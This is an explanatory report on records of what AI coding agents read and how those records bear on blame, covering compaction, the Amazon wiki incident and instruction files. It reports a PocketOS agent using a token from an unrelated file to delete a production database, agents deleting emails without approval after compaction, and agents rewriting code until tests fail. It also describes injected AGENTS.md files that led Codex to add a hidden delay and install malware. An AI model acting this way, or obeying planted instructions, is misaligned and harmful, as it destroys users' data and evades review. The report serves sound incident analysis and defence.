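# Records of what an AI coding agent read before it wrote code, and their bearing on responsibility

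## What a coding agent reads, and what a record of it can show

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that carries out a programmer's plain-English request by calling tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code. It reads a good deal of text that the programmer may never look at, including documentation, old source code, web pages and instruction files that colleagues left in the project. Some of the agent's errors and security flaws come from mistakes in that text, and others occur because the agent never opened a relevant file.

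When a flaw like that turns up, people want to know what the agent had read. Here, a read is any content that a prompt, an automatic load or a tool call gave the model. A read record is a stored account of those reads that includes at least what the agent read, which version it read and when.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out its tool calls and decides what text it receives. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next step, and its size is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

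The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and finally the request. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The model answers with a tool call, `cat README.md`, a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and the printed text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call.

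The README is still visible ten steps later only because the harness has sent it ten more times. The request sent at each step is therefore a nearly complete record of what the model could see at that step. It omits a system message that OpenAI's server adds, which the program on the user's machine does not control.

### How content gets in

The user's words are a tiny part of what a coding agent reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a sample session, with representative token counts, in which the user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. The prompt takes 45 tokens. Roughly 7,850 tokens come before it, including a 4,200-token system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), a 1,800-token project instruction file, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and the names of external tools. None of this earlier text appears in the user's terminal.

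The harness loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to tell the agent how to work in a project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md in the working folder and the folders above it, but loads those in subfolders only once the agent touches a file there. A CLAUDE.md can import other files, up to four steps deep. By default, Claude Code loads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above, and a developer's private, uncommitted CLAUDE.local.md counts for this check. That private file can therefore keep the team's AGENTS.md from loading, so two people working on the same version of the code can have agents that have read different instructions.

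The agent then asks for files to read. In the sample session it opens four source files totaling 6,900 tokens, while the user sees only a line such as "Read auth.ts" for each. It also searches for code. The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined rely on text search, file-name patterns and syntax parsing, and none uses vector embeddings, which rank passages by numerical similarity. Text search helps with records because anyone with the same version of the files can repeat a search and get the same lines back.

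Shell commands are hard to classify as reads because almost any program can print a file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code recognises a short list of commands as file views, including `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `grep`, provided the command covers a single file and has no pipe or redirect. A Python script that prints the same file shows the model the same text but is not on the list. On macOS and Linux, the agent's ordinary searches also go through the shell by default, so any hook (a program of the user's that the harness runs at set points) receives them as shell calls. *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how agents explore code, counts a file as accessed only when its contents reach the agent, mostly through read commands or searches that print matching text, so a folder listing that only names the file would not count.

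Web pages and external tools bring in text from outside the project. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent call an outside service, such as a company database. An investigator can go back through a source file's version history, but a web page may change within hours, and a record that keeps only its address doesn't preserve the text the agent read.

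Last, an agent can hand work to a subagent, a helper with its own context window. In Anthropic's sample session, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. The main agent writes the fix from that summary, without the files in its window. If the subagent misread something, a record of the main conversation alone would contain the mistake but not its source.

Some actions that look like reads give the model only part of the text, or none of it. When a command prints too much, Claude Code saves the output to disk and gives the model a file path and a short preview. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) describes similar handling of oversized results from MCP tools. The log records a successful command, even though most of the output never reached the model. Older Claude models must read a file before they change it, but newer ones can, under certain conditions,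 edit a file they have not read, so a changed file in a commit is weak evidence that the agent looked at the rest of it.

### Compaction

When a long session reaches the limit of the context window, the harness usually compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another source-code study, found that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all do this once the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code also compacts, and its summary keeps the user's requests and important snippets, but Anthropic warns that afterwards Claude "won't have the exact code it read earlier."

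According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code restores some of the lost text right after compaction by re-reading up to five files, the most recently modified of those it had read or edited. A file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. Documentation tends to rank low in this selection, because an agent usually reads a document once and doesn't edit it. The harness also reloads the top-level CLAUDE.md from disk, so the model gets a different version if somebody has edited it in the meantime. Instruction files in subfolders stay out of the context until the agent next accesses a file there.

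Omissions from a summary can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. When told to continue afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. They also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, ran the matching coding sessions through several compactors, and found that even the best kept only 28.6% of the constraints. The deletions are harder to dismiss than this figure, which may not carry over to the summaries that a frontier model writes inside its own product, because most of the compactors were smaller open-weight models, some with prompts borrowed from commercial tools.

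*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shrinking an agent's context on a benchmark of real software bugs. Methods that simply cut out old tool output left a visible gap, and the agent re-read files between 3.8 and 5 more times per task than with its full history. With a summary, it re-read files only 2.35 more times and opened fewer new ones. Nguyen and colleagues think the agent relies on a plausible paraphrase instead of returning to the source. They tested one model with a very tight limit of 16,000 tokens, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens, so many sessions will end before any compaction happens.

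A summary also makes a poor read record, for a reason that *KVMem* (2026) puts in symbols. Let H be the full history and C(H) its compacted form. Because compaction throws information away, two different histories can give the same result:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Two sessions can leave identical summaries even if only one of them opened a certain document. The problem is more basic with Codex, because its current method returns an encrypted block in place of the old conversation, and a user who opens the saved session can't read the block.

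A harness can still keep the full history somewhere else. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes storing every message where the agent can consult it when needed. Claude Code already writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, called the session transcript. That file can hold the full text of a document long after the document has left the model's context.

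### Four layers

A claim that the agent "had" a document can therefore mean four different things, and people in a dispute tend to slide between them.

| Layer | What it means | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Access scope | The agent was able to open the document | Permission settings; the list of files in the project |
| Read | Some or all of its content entered the context window | A session transcript that includes tool results |
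| Still in context | The content was in the window when the agent wrote the code | A copy of the request sent at that step; a transcript that marks each compaction |
| Reliance | A different text would have given different code | Repeat runs with the document changed or removed |

A coding agent can access many files that it never reads, so its access proves little about what it read. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can access the project's files, other files with permission, and any command the user could run from the terminal. The guide's remark that "Claude sees your whole project" is true only of access. In its sample session, Claude opened four source files before its first fix. A hook that fires just before a file read can show that the agent tried to read the file, but the tool's result is needed to show what came back. For *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark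 of how agents find relevant code, researchers likewise logged tool calls, retrieved files and edit steps, then went through the logs by hand to trace how each agent reached its fix.

People often skip the third layer, but an investigator who has the transcript and knows where compaction took place can usually work it out. Claude Code's developer kit emits a marker message at each compaction, so a log that keeps the markers shows whether compaction happened between the read and the edit.

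Reliance is the layer that matters most for blame, and a log of reads cannot show it. Sometimes the effect of a text is clear. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the project's instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. But much of what is in the context window seems to have no effect. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) tested a model on 70 bug fixes that each spanned several files, and found that when the model was given the code it had to edit, removing all the surrounding code did no harm. The model had one attempt at each fix and the researchers had already located the code to edit, so this is weak evidence about an agent that must find that code itself. An agent can also break an instruction that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the no-deletion rule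 right after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions out of 100.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A developer asks an agent to add a password-reset endpoint to a web application, the part of the server that emails a forgetful user a link. The link contains a token, and whoever holds the token can set a new password. The project has a page, docs/reset-flow.md, with the sentence "Reset tokens never expire" on line 22. The team has since changed that rule, and nobody has updated the page. The agent writes a token that never expires, which means that an old email in a stolen mailbox remains a working key to the account. Its read record looks like this:

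| Time | Source | Version hash | Lines | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | AGENTS.md | 5c1e9a7 | 1–48 | Automatic load at start |
| 10:14:31 | Developer's prompt | e08b3d4 | 1 | Typed message |
| 10:14:40 | Search for "reset" | 91f7c26 | 6 matches | `grep` in the shell |
| 10:14:52 | auth/tokens.py | b72d05f | 1–140 | File-read tool |
| 10:15:06 | docs/reset-flow.md | 2ad84e1 | 1–37 | `cat` in the shell |

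The version hash is a content hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. For the prompt and the search, it is computed from the words that entered the context window. The hash is useful because files can change during a session. If a developer switches to another branch of the code, for example, the files on disk change while the conversation keeps the old text. Even a correct hash of a file on disk may not identify the exact text the model received, because Claude Code strips certain comments from a CLAUDE.md before loading it.

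The first three layers are easy to establish from this record. The agent could open the outdated page and did, and anyone can look up the version it read in the project's history. If it wrote the endpoint at 10:16 and no compaction occurred after it read the page, line 22 was still in the model's context.

Line 22 may not have caused the flaw. auth/tokens.py may have a helper function that creates tokens without an expiry time by default, and the agent may have just called it. The model might also have left out the expiry anyway, since the prompt didn't ask for one. Any of these causes would produce the same five lines, so telling them apart takes an experiment, such as running the task again without the page.

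Several people and companies might be held responsible for the token. The developer set the task, did not mention expiry, and accepted the result. A reviewer approved the change, perhaps without knowing that the page existed. Whoever wrote docs/reset-flow.md left a false sentence where an agent would find it, and the hash in the last row can be traced through the project's history to a name. The employer chose the agent, decided what it could open, and may have required someone to check its work. The vendor built the model and the harness, and in most cases the vendor's own program writes the record that everyone else will use as evidence.

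## Two production failures that began with something an agent read

In March 2026, Amazon had a real failure similar to the invented password-reset case, when an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The next month, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, found an access key in a file and used it to delete the company's customer database. Both failures affected production, the live system that customers use. People argued in public over who was at fault, but neither Amazon's statement nor the PocketOS founder's account includes a log of what the AI had read.

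### Amazon's outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a single week. The worst came on March 5, when for six hours shoppers could not check out, open their account information or see prices. Three days earlier, the site had shown wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, summarizing a press report, said that earlier disruption involved about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and listed Amazon's AI tool Q among the triggers.

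The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail technology teams reviewed the outages at their weekly meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce infrastructure, had told staff by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently." According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

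The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for that meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion alone proves little, because an editor could have cut the line after learning that the incidents had other causes, or to protect a company that was pushing its engineers to use AI. Treadwell's own note is stronger evidence. According to CNBC, he wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

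Amazon replied on its corporate website that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki." The company wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had since updated its internal guidance. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV nonetheless described a 90-day "reset" in which two people had to review an engineer's changes. Both accounts can be true if the rule covered every change, whether or not an AI tool had helped with it.

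Amazon did not identify the incident. The wrong delivery times on March 2 are the most likely candidate because of Q's reported role, but that is an inference. The six-hour outage is a poor fit because Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the commentary still conflated the two. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, presents the six-hour "meltdown" as if the wiki advice had caused it, which nothing in Amazon's account supports.

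### A cause "unrelated to AI"

Amazon also wrote that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI." It blamed its systems, which had let a "user error" by an engineering team do more damage than it should have. But in Amazon's own account, somebody let a wiki page go out of date, an AI tool inferred something false from it, an engineer acted on the tool's advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. A change at any of these steps might have prevented or limited the incident, and the tool's inference was plainly related to AI.

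The statement makes more sense if "the cause" means the cause of the incident's size. Engineers often make mistakes and a well-built site contains them, so a review of why one mistake reached so many customers will lead to the systems, which are sensible to fix. Stale wiki pages also misled engineers long before AI tools could read them, and this engineer might have made the same error after reading the page without an AI tool.

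Amazon gave no evidence for that last possibility, though, and its word "inferred" suggests the page did not state the bad advice outright. Someone who opened the page might have noticed an old date or a link to newer guidance, which a tool's short answer can leave out. The engineer's share of the fault is just as unclear. Fortune (2026) quoted an unnamed Amazon engineer who thought people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether." This is one person's impression of code review, so it does little to explain why a different engineer trusted a piece of advice.

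The denial about AI-written code would be true even if an engineer had typed in, character by character, a change that an AI tool recommended. The earlier version of the internal document used the phrase "GenAI-assisted changes," which would cover that case. The document and the denial can therefore both be accurate.

Roytburg's March 12 quotation of the key sentence has "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool." Either Amazon edited the page or the quotation was inaccurate. The difference matters because an agent usually searches for its own sources, whereas with a simpler chat tool the engineer may have chosen the source and pasted it in.

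Amazon had blamed "user error" before, for a December 2025 outage involving its Kiro coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* covers that dispute, which was about permissions rather than what the agent had read.

### What a read record would have settled at Amazon

The statement that a tool "inferred" advice from a wiki is a claim of reliance, the hardest of the four layers to prove. Amazon may have logs that support this claim, but it published no evidence even for the easier claim that the tool had read the page.

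A read record would have included the page, its version and the time of the read. An investigator could then check the wiki's history to see whether the text was already wrong that day, for how long, and who had last edited it. The record would also have listed whatever else the tool read. If the tool had the current guidance in its context and still followed the old page, the model handled its sources badly. If the wiki held only the old page, the people who maintained it bear more of the responsibility.

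The full session transcript would have added the tool's reply, which would show whether the engineer could see the source. The engineer has a fair chance of catching the problem if the reply includes a link and a date, but almost none if it is a confidently worded paragraph with no source. The Wharton article, by Jon Iwry, advises companies to make agents cite up-to-date sources and to keep audit trails. Both are worth having, but the model writes its own citations and can leave out a page it used, so the harness's list of reads is better evidence.

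Iwry also calls the error a "wiki hallucination," though "hallucination" usually means that a model made something up. If the page contained the outdated rule, the tool may have repeated it accurately. Only comparing the page with the advice could show which happened.

A record would have left other questions open. Only repeat runs could show whether the model would have given the same advice without the page. A list of the tool's reads would not show whether the engineer followed a link to the source, although the wiki's access log might. No log could show whether a careful engineer would have checked first, or why one error reached so many customers. To address the larger dispute over whether AI-assisted changes were behind a series of incidents, Amazon would have needed records for every change involved, not just this session.

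### PocketOS and the token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder posted an account on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

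According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not what the system expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act on an account. It found one and sent Railway a single request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

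The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway had restored everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies off-site.

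The two first-hand accounts roughly agree on where the token was. Crane wrote that it was in a file "completely unrelated" to the task, and that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's own machine. Neither named the file or folder, or described how the agent came to open the file. Crane wrote in his post that the agent was "looking for" a token, but he later told a critic that "how it found it is mind-boggling," in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reprints.

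A read record would have filled this gap. It would have shown the file's path, when it was opened and by what command, and the entries just before it would have shown what the agent was doing. An agent that searched folder after folder for a usable key has behaved much worse than one that had already come across the key in a broad text search. Responsibility would fall mainly on Cursor and Anthropic in the first case, and more of it would fall on whoever left a working key in plain text in the second.

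The agent's instructions are also less certain than the coverage suggested. Crane wrote that PocketOS had configured explicit safety rules, but he did not reproduce the file. The rules are known mainly from the agent's own message after the deletion, which quotes one rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. As quoted, the second rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent had sent a web request to a hosting company and had not used Git, the program that tracks versions of source code. The agent's message connected the two only by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push," a Git command that can overwrite earlier work. Crane described the quoted rules as "consistent with" Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own rules. A copy of the request that Cursor sent to the model would have shown the exact text.

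### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed both vendors, and Railway somewhat more. He wrote that Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands had not stopped this one. He also wrote that Railway had accepted an irreversible deletion without confirmation, stored backups beside the data they were meant to protect, and issued tokens that worked on everything. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model for a later post.

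Some readers replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The two sides meant different things by "access." The token was within the agent's access scope because PocketOS ran the agent on a machine where it could open the file containing it, even though nobody meant the agent to read that file. Reading it then widened the scope from one computer to everything the token could reach at Railway. Crane did accept one fault, "having a production key on our computer."

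Railway defended its system but also admitted faults in it. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible." Some days later he told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had held a token with full permissions and called an outdated part of Railway's system (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab similarly argued that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system processed it as it would any other, but he conceded more. Narrower tokens existed, contrary to Crane's complaint, but the steps for creating a token had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the route the agent took deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

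ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no answer from either. The article also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's own product, and a reader who believed this would hold Railway responsible for another company's software.

### Wrong text and unneeded text

At Amazon, the wiki page was wrong, and correcting it would have removed the bad advice at its source. The PocketOS token did damage because it was valid, so making the file that held it more accurate would not have helped. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent or used one with fewer permissions, and Railway could have made the deletion reversible, as it later did.

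The two cases also call for different records. For a wiki page, the version matters a great deal. For a token, it hardly matters, and the useful details are the file's path, the time and the steps that led the agent to it. Keeping the file's full text could be dangerous, because the log would contain a working token.

Reliance is much easier to establish at PocketOS, and no repeat runs are necessary. Railway acts only on authenticated requests and the agent's request carried the token, so the deletion could not have gone through without that read or another like it. The token explains how the agent was able to delete the volume, but not why it tried to. To find out why, an investigator would have to look at the mismatch, the instructions and the model.

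The agent wrote in its message to Crane that it had not checked Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments, and that omission may have mattered too. Crane had evidently missed the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

In the PocketOS case, outsiders have more use for a record of what the agent read than they do in the Amazon case, because PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway are separate businesses. Crane wrote that he had contacted a lawyer. Amazon employed the engineer and owned the wiki, the site and, if the engineer used Q, the AI tool, so it could investigate itself and publish whatever summary it liked.

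### The agent's confession as evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing." Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported an earlier case in which a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes and apologized for a "catastrophic failure on my part." PC Gamer took the PocketOS reply to mean that the AI had known it was breaking its rules and pressed on. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful, advising readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot.

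The Verge's caution is right, and the agent loop explains why. Crane's question was added to the end of the conversation, and the model generated a reply to fit. Unless the harness had compacted its earlier tool calls, the model could read them, much as Crane could. It had no separate record of its reasons beyond, at best, some reasoning text generated at the time, and Crane did not publish any.

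An upset owner was also asking for an explanation, and the rules were apparently still in the model's context, so a model would naturally apologize and list the rules it broke, whatever actually led to the deletion. Crane published one answer. Asking several times from the same point in the conversation would have shown whether the model gave the same reasons each time.

Parts of the reply can still be checked, and some of them are probably true.

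| What the agent wrote afterwards | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | The prompts in the session transcript |
| Its system rules forbade destructive git commands | The request that the harness sent to the model |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | A complete read record with no such entry |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning text from just before the call, if any exists; otherwise nothing |

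People quoted the last kind of claim most, and it is the hardest to verify. Even reasoning text from before the call may not reflect what produced the call, but the model wrote it before anyone was looking for someone to blame.

A log made at the time is stronger evidence because the harness records each tool call without relying on the model to decide what was important. In its published confession, the agent listed four failings: guessing, running a destructive action that nobody had requested, not understanding what it was doing, and not reading the documentation. It did not mention taking a token from an unrelated file, the read that made the deletion possible. A log of file reads and shell commands would have included an entry for that file.

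## Instruction files that were wrong or tampered with

A log of file reads and shell commands can omit an instruction file, because the harness loads it without a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md files "before doing any work." Every session in the project starts with the same text, so one bad line can affect everyone on the team.

A reviewer may never see a wrong or tampered line in an instruction file, because a review normally shows only the lines that changed and the agent rarely changes its own instructions. Some instruction files are in the developer's personal folder, outside the project.

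### Why agents trust the file over the code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, trace the problem to how the instruction file and the source code reach the model. Claude Code and Codex both put the instruction file in a user message, as something to obey, while source code arrives as tool output. Vendors train models to rank instructions above tool output to keep a sentence on a web page from taking over the agent. The same ranking puts an outdated line in AGENTS.md above the code it once described.

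Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one convention and the instruction file called for another, such as `print` instead of logging. They tested each kind of conflict in both directions, so a model's bias toward one convention could not explain the result. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. Of 720 choices, 90.1% matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

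Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, giving existing code priority, and 91.4% of choices matched the code. Two developers could therefore run the same agent on the same project and get opposite results, and a reviewer couldn't tell why from either pull request (a proposed change that others review). The projects were tiny and every one contained a conflict, so 90% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday work.

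### How often the files are wrong

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 GitHub repositories. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. They scored readability with the Flesch formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word and gives harder text a lower score. Median scores ranged from 42 for Claude Code to 51 for Codex, compared with 60 to 70 for an average newspaper. These scores are weak evidence that people struggle with the files, because one inspector's own ratings of 100 files barely tracked them, and some of the files that scored as hardest had the fullest descriptions of the project.

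Between 59% and 67% of the instruction files changed in more than one commit, with a median gap of one to three days between edits. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any, so old lines tend to stay. But Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories that found 73.8% of such files were never edited after the first commit.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also sorted the contents of 332 files by hand. About 76% covered testing and only 14.8% covered security. An agent that writes an insecure login page may have read every instruction the project had without finding any about security.

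In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked whether instruction files are accurate. They took 3,602 files from 3,346 open-source projects and extracted two kinds of claim that a program can test. A path claim gives the location of a file or folder. A dependency rule forbids one part of the code from importing another part or an outside library.

Their program could not find 2,182 of 41,090 paths, or 5.3%. Many of these were not errors, because the text was giving an example or naming a folder on the user's own machine. A hand check of 180 missing paths confirmed 76 as real errors, or 42%, which gives the estimate

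5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%.

READMEs in the same projects had an error rate of 3.5%, which Ghimire and Damian regard as similar. The 2.2% error rate is a share of claims, so it is consistent with another study that Xu and Wu cite, in which a checker flagged outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 28% of projects had at least one path that the program could not find.

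They also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months each. In that time 2.6% went stale, typically within three weeks of being written. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, most often in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when observation ended, a median of 59 days after the path disappeared. Slightly more than half of the real errors were there from the day the claim was written, for example because the file described a planned layout that nobody built. The median file was observed for only 67 days, so these figures are weak evidence about files neglected for two years.

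Dependency rules did much worse. Of 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project's file banned a JSON library from its "business code," which imported that library in 107 places. Several of these teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted, usually without saying it was a goal. The 18% is probably too low, because a hand check of 40 rules that seemed to hold found 5 that the code was breaking.

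When a rule in an instruction file conflicts with existing code, it is hard to decide whether the agent made a mistake. The agent should follow the rule if it is a goal the team is working toward, and the code if the rule is left over from an earlier practice. The wording may be identical in both cases, so an investigator has to ask the team which it was, even with a perfect record of what the agent read.

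### Who left the stale line

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real instruction files, including one from pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. Its AGENTS.md gave a test command for a folder that the developers moved in July 2026. The researchers planted small bugs and had two models fix them in 732 runs, with each line left stale, corrected or removed.

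In 78 of the 80 runs where pyflow's instruction file gave an outdated test path, the agents used that path. The command ran no tests, but the agents had piped its output through another program, which reported success. As a result, the first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs. The agents usually noticed within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Sonnet made about two extra tool calls. No agent corrected the instruction file. Another of the three lines gave an old code location that the tasks did not need, and the agents never used it.

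The pyflow line was correct until someone moved the tests, and the people who made the next two edits to the file didn't correct it. A record of who last changed the file would identify the author of the latest edit, who may have had nothing to do with the tests. To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator needs both the line's history and the commit that moved the folder.

### An instruction file from a malicious library

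Someone can also put a false instruction in an instruction file on purpose. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a test of Codex by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious library, added it as a dependency to a small program that prints a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting.

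| Step | What happened | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The library ran and wrote an instruction file into the project folder | Nothing, because Git was not tracking the file |
| Read | Codex read the file and treated it as the project's own instructions | Nothing |
| Edit | Codex added a five-minute delay, plus a comment aimed at AI summarizers | Both, in the changed lines |
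| Summary | A summarizing model read the comment and left out the delay | A description with no mention of the delay |

The library wrote the file only when running inside Codex, so a developer testing the program on an ordinary computer would not have come across it. The summary was misleading because the model that wrote it had read a second tampered text, the comment in the code. The record would also have to cover what that model read, as it would for a subagent.

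The modified program that NVIDIA printed contains an unrequested delay, and the requested change to the greeting is missing. A reviewer could easily spot these problems in a program of a few lines, but would find it much harder in a change of several hundred. NVIDIA gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Testing OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to a compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would be able to see the change. On August 19 it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment" but argued that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

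OpenAI's reply is mostly right about the damage. The library could already run its own code during the build and in the finished program, so it could have caused a five-minute delay without Codex.

The reply is weaker on who added the delay. Malicious code normally stays in the library, so a team that removes the library removes the code. Here the delay ended up in the project's own source, where it would remain after the library was gone. Tracing that line through the project's history would lead to a Codex session and a developer who had asked for a new greeting. A library that can write files could also have edited the source directly, but then Codex might have mentioned the odd change in its summary.

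OpenAI's reply also assumes that the attacker already has a malicious library in the project. A later case did not start with one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever found on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was written to make Codex install a malicious package. Nobody knows how it got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the malicious code in more than 90% of attempts.

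In that case the instruction file came first and would have brought in the malicious package, the reverse of NVIDIA's scenario. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, which limits the exposure, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, OpenAI's comparison with a compromised dependency does not cover an attack that starts with the instruction file.

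### What the record needs to contain

A useful record has to include both the files the harness loaded and those the agent requested, and mark which is which. In the NVIDIA case, it is unclear how the bad instructions reached the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex collects instruction files once, when a run starts, but NVIDIA describes the library as writing its file during the task. Codex may have worked differently in 2025, so that the harness supplied the instructions automatically, or the model may have opened the new file itself and chosen to follow it even though it was unfamiliar.

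Existing tools cover some of this. OpenAI directs users to Codex's log, or to a session file if they have turned on session logging, to check which instruction files Codex loaded. Anthropic provides a hook for audit logs that fires whenever Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md or a rules file. The hook does not fire when Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md directly, though it does when a CLAUDE.md imports one. A company that relied only on this hook could therefore have no entry for an AGENTS.md, the kind of file used in both attacks.

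The record also needs a hash of the instruction file's content, taken when the agent loads it. NVIDIA's file was never in the project's history, so nobody could look it up afterwards. A hash that matched no committed version would at least show that the agent had followed instructions from outside that history. The record should also keep a copy of the file, because its text can't be recovered from the hash.

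That copy should contain the text the model received, which may be shorter than the file. By default, Codex stops adding instruction files once they reach a combined 32 KiB. Anthropic gives the model only the start of an oversized CLAUDE.md in a subfolder.

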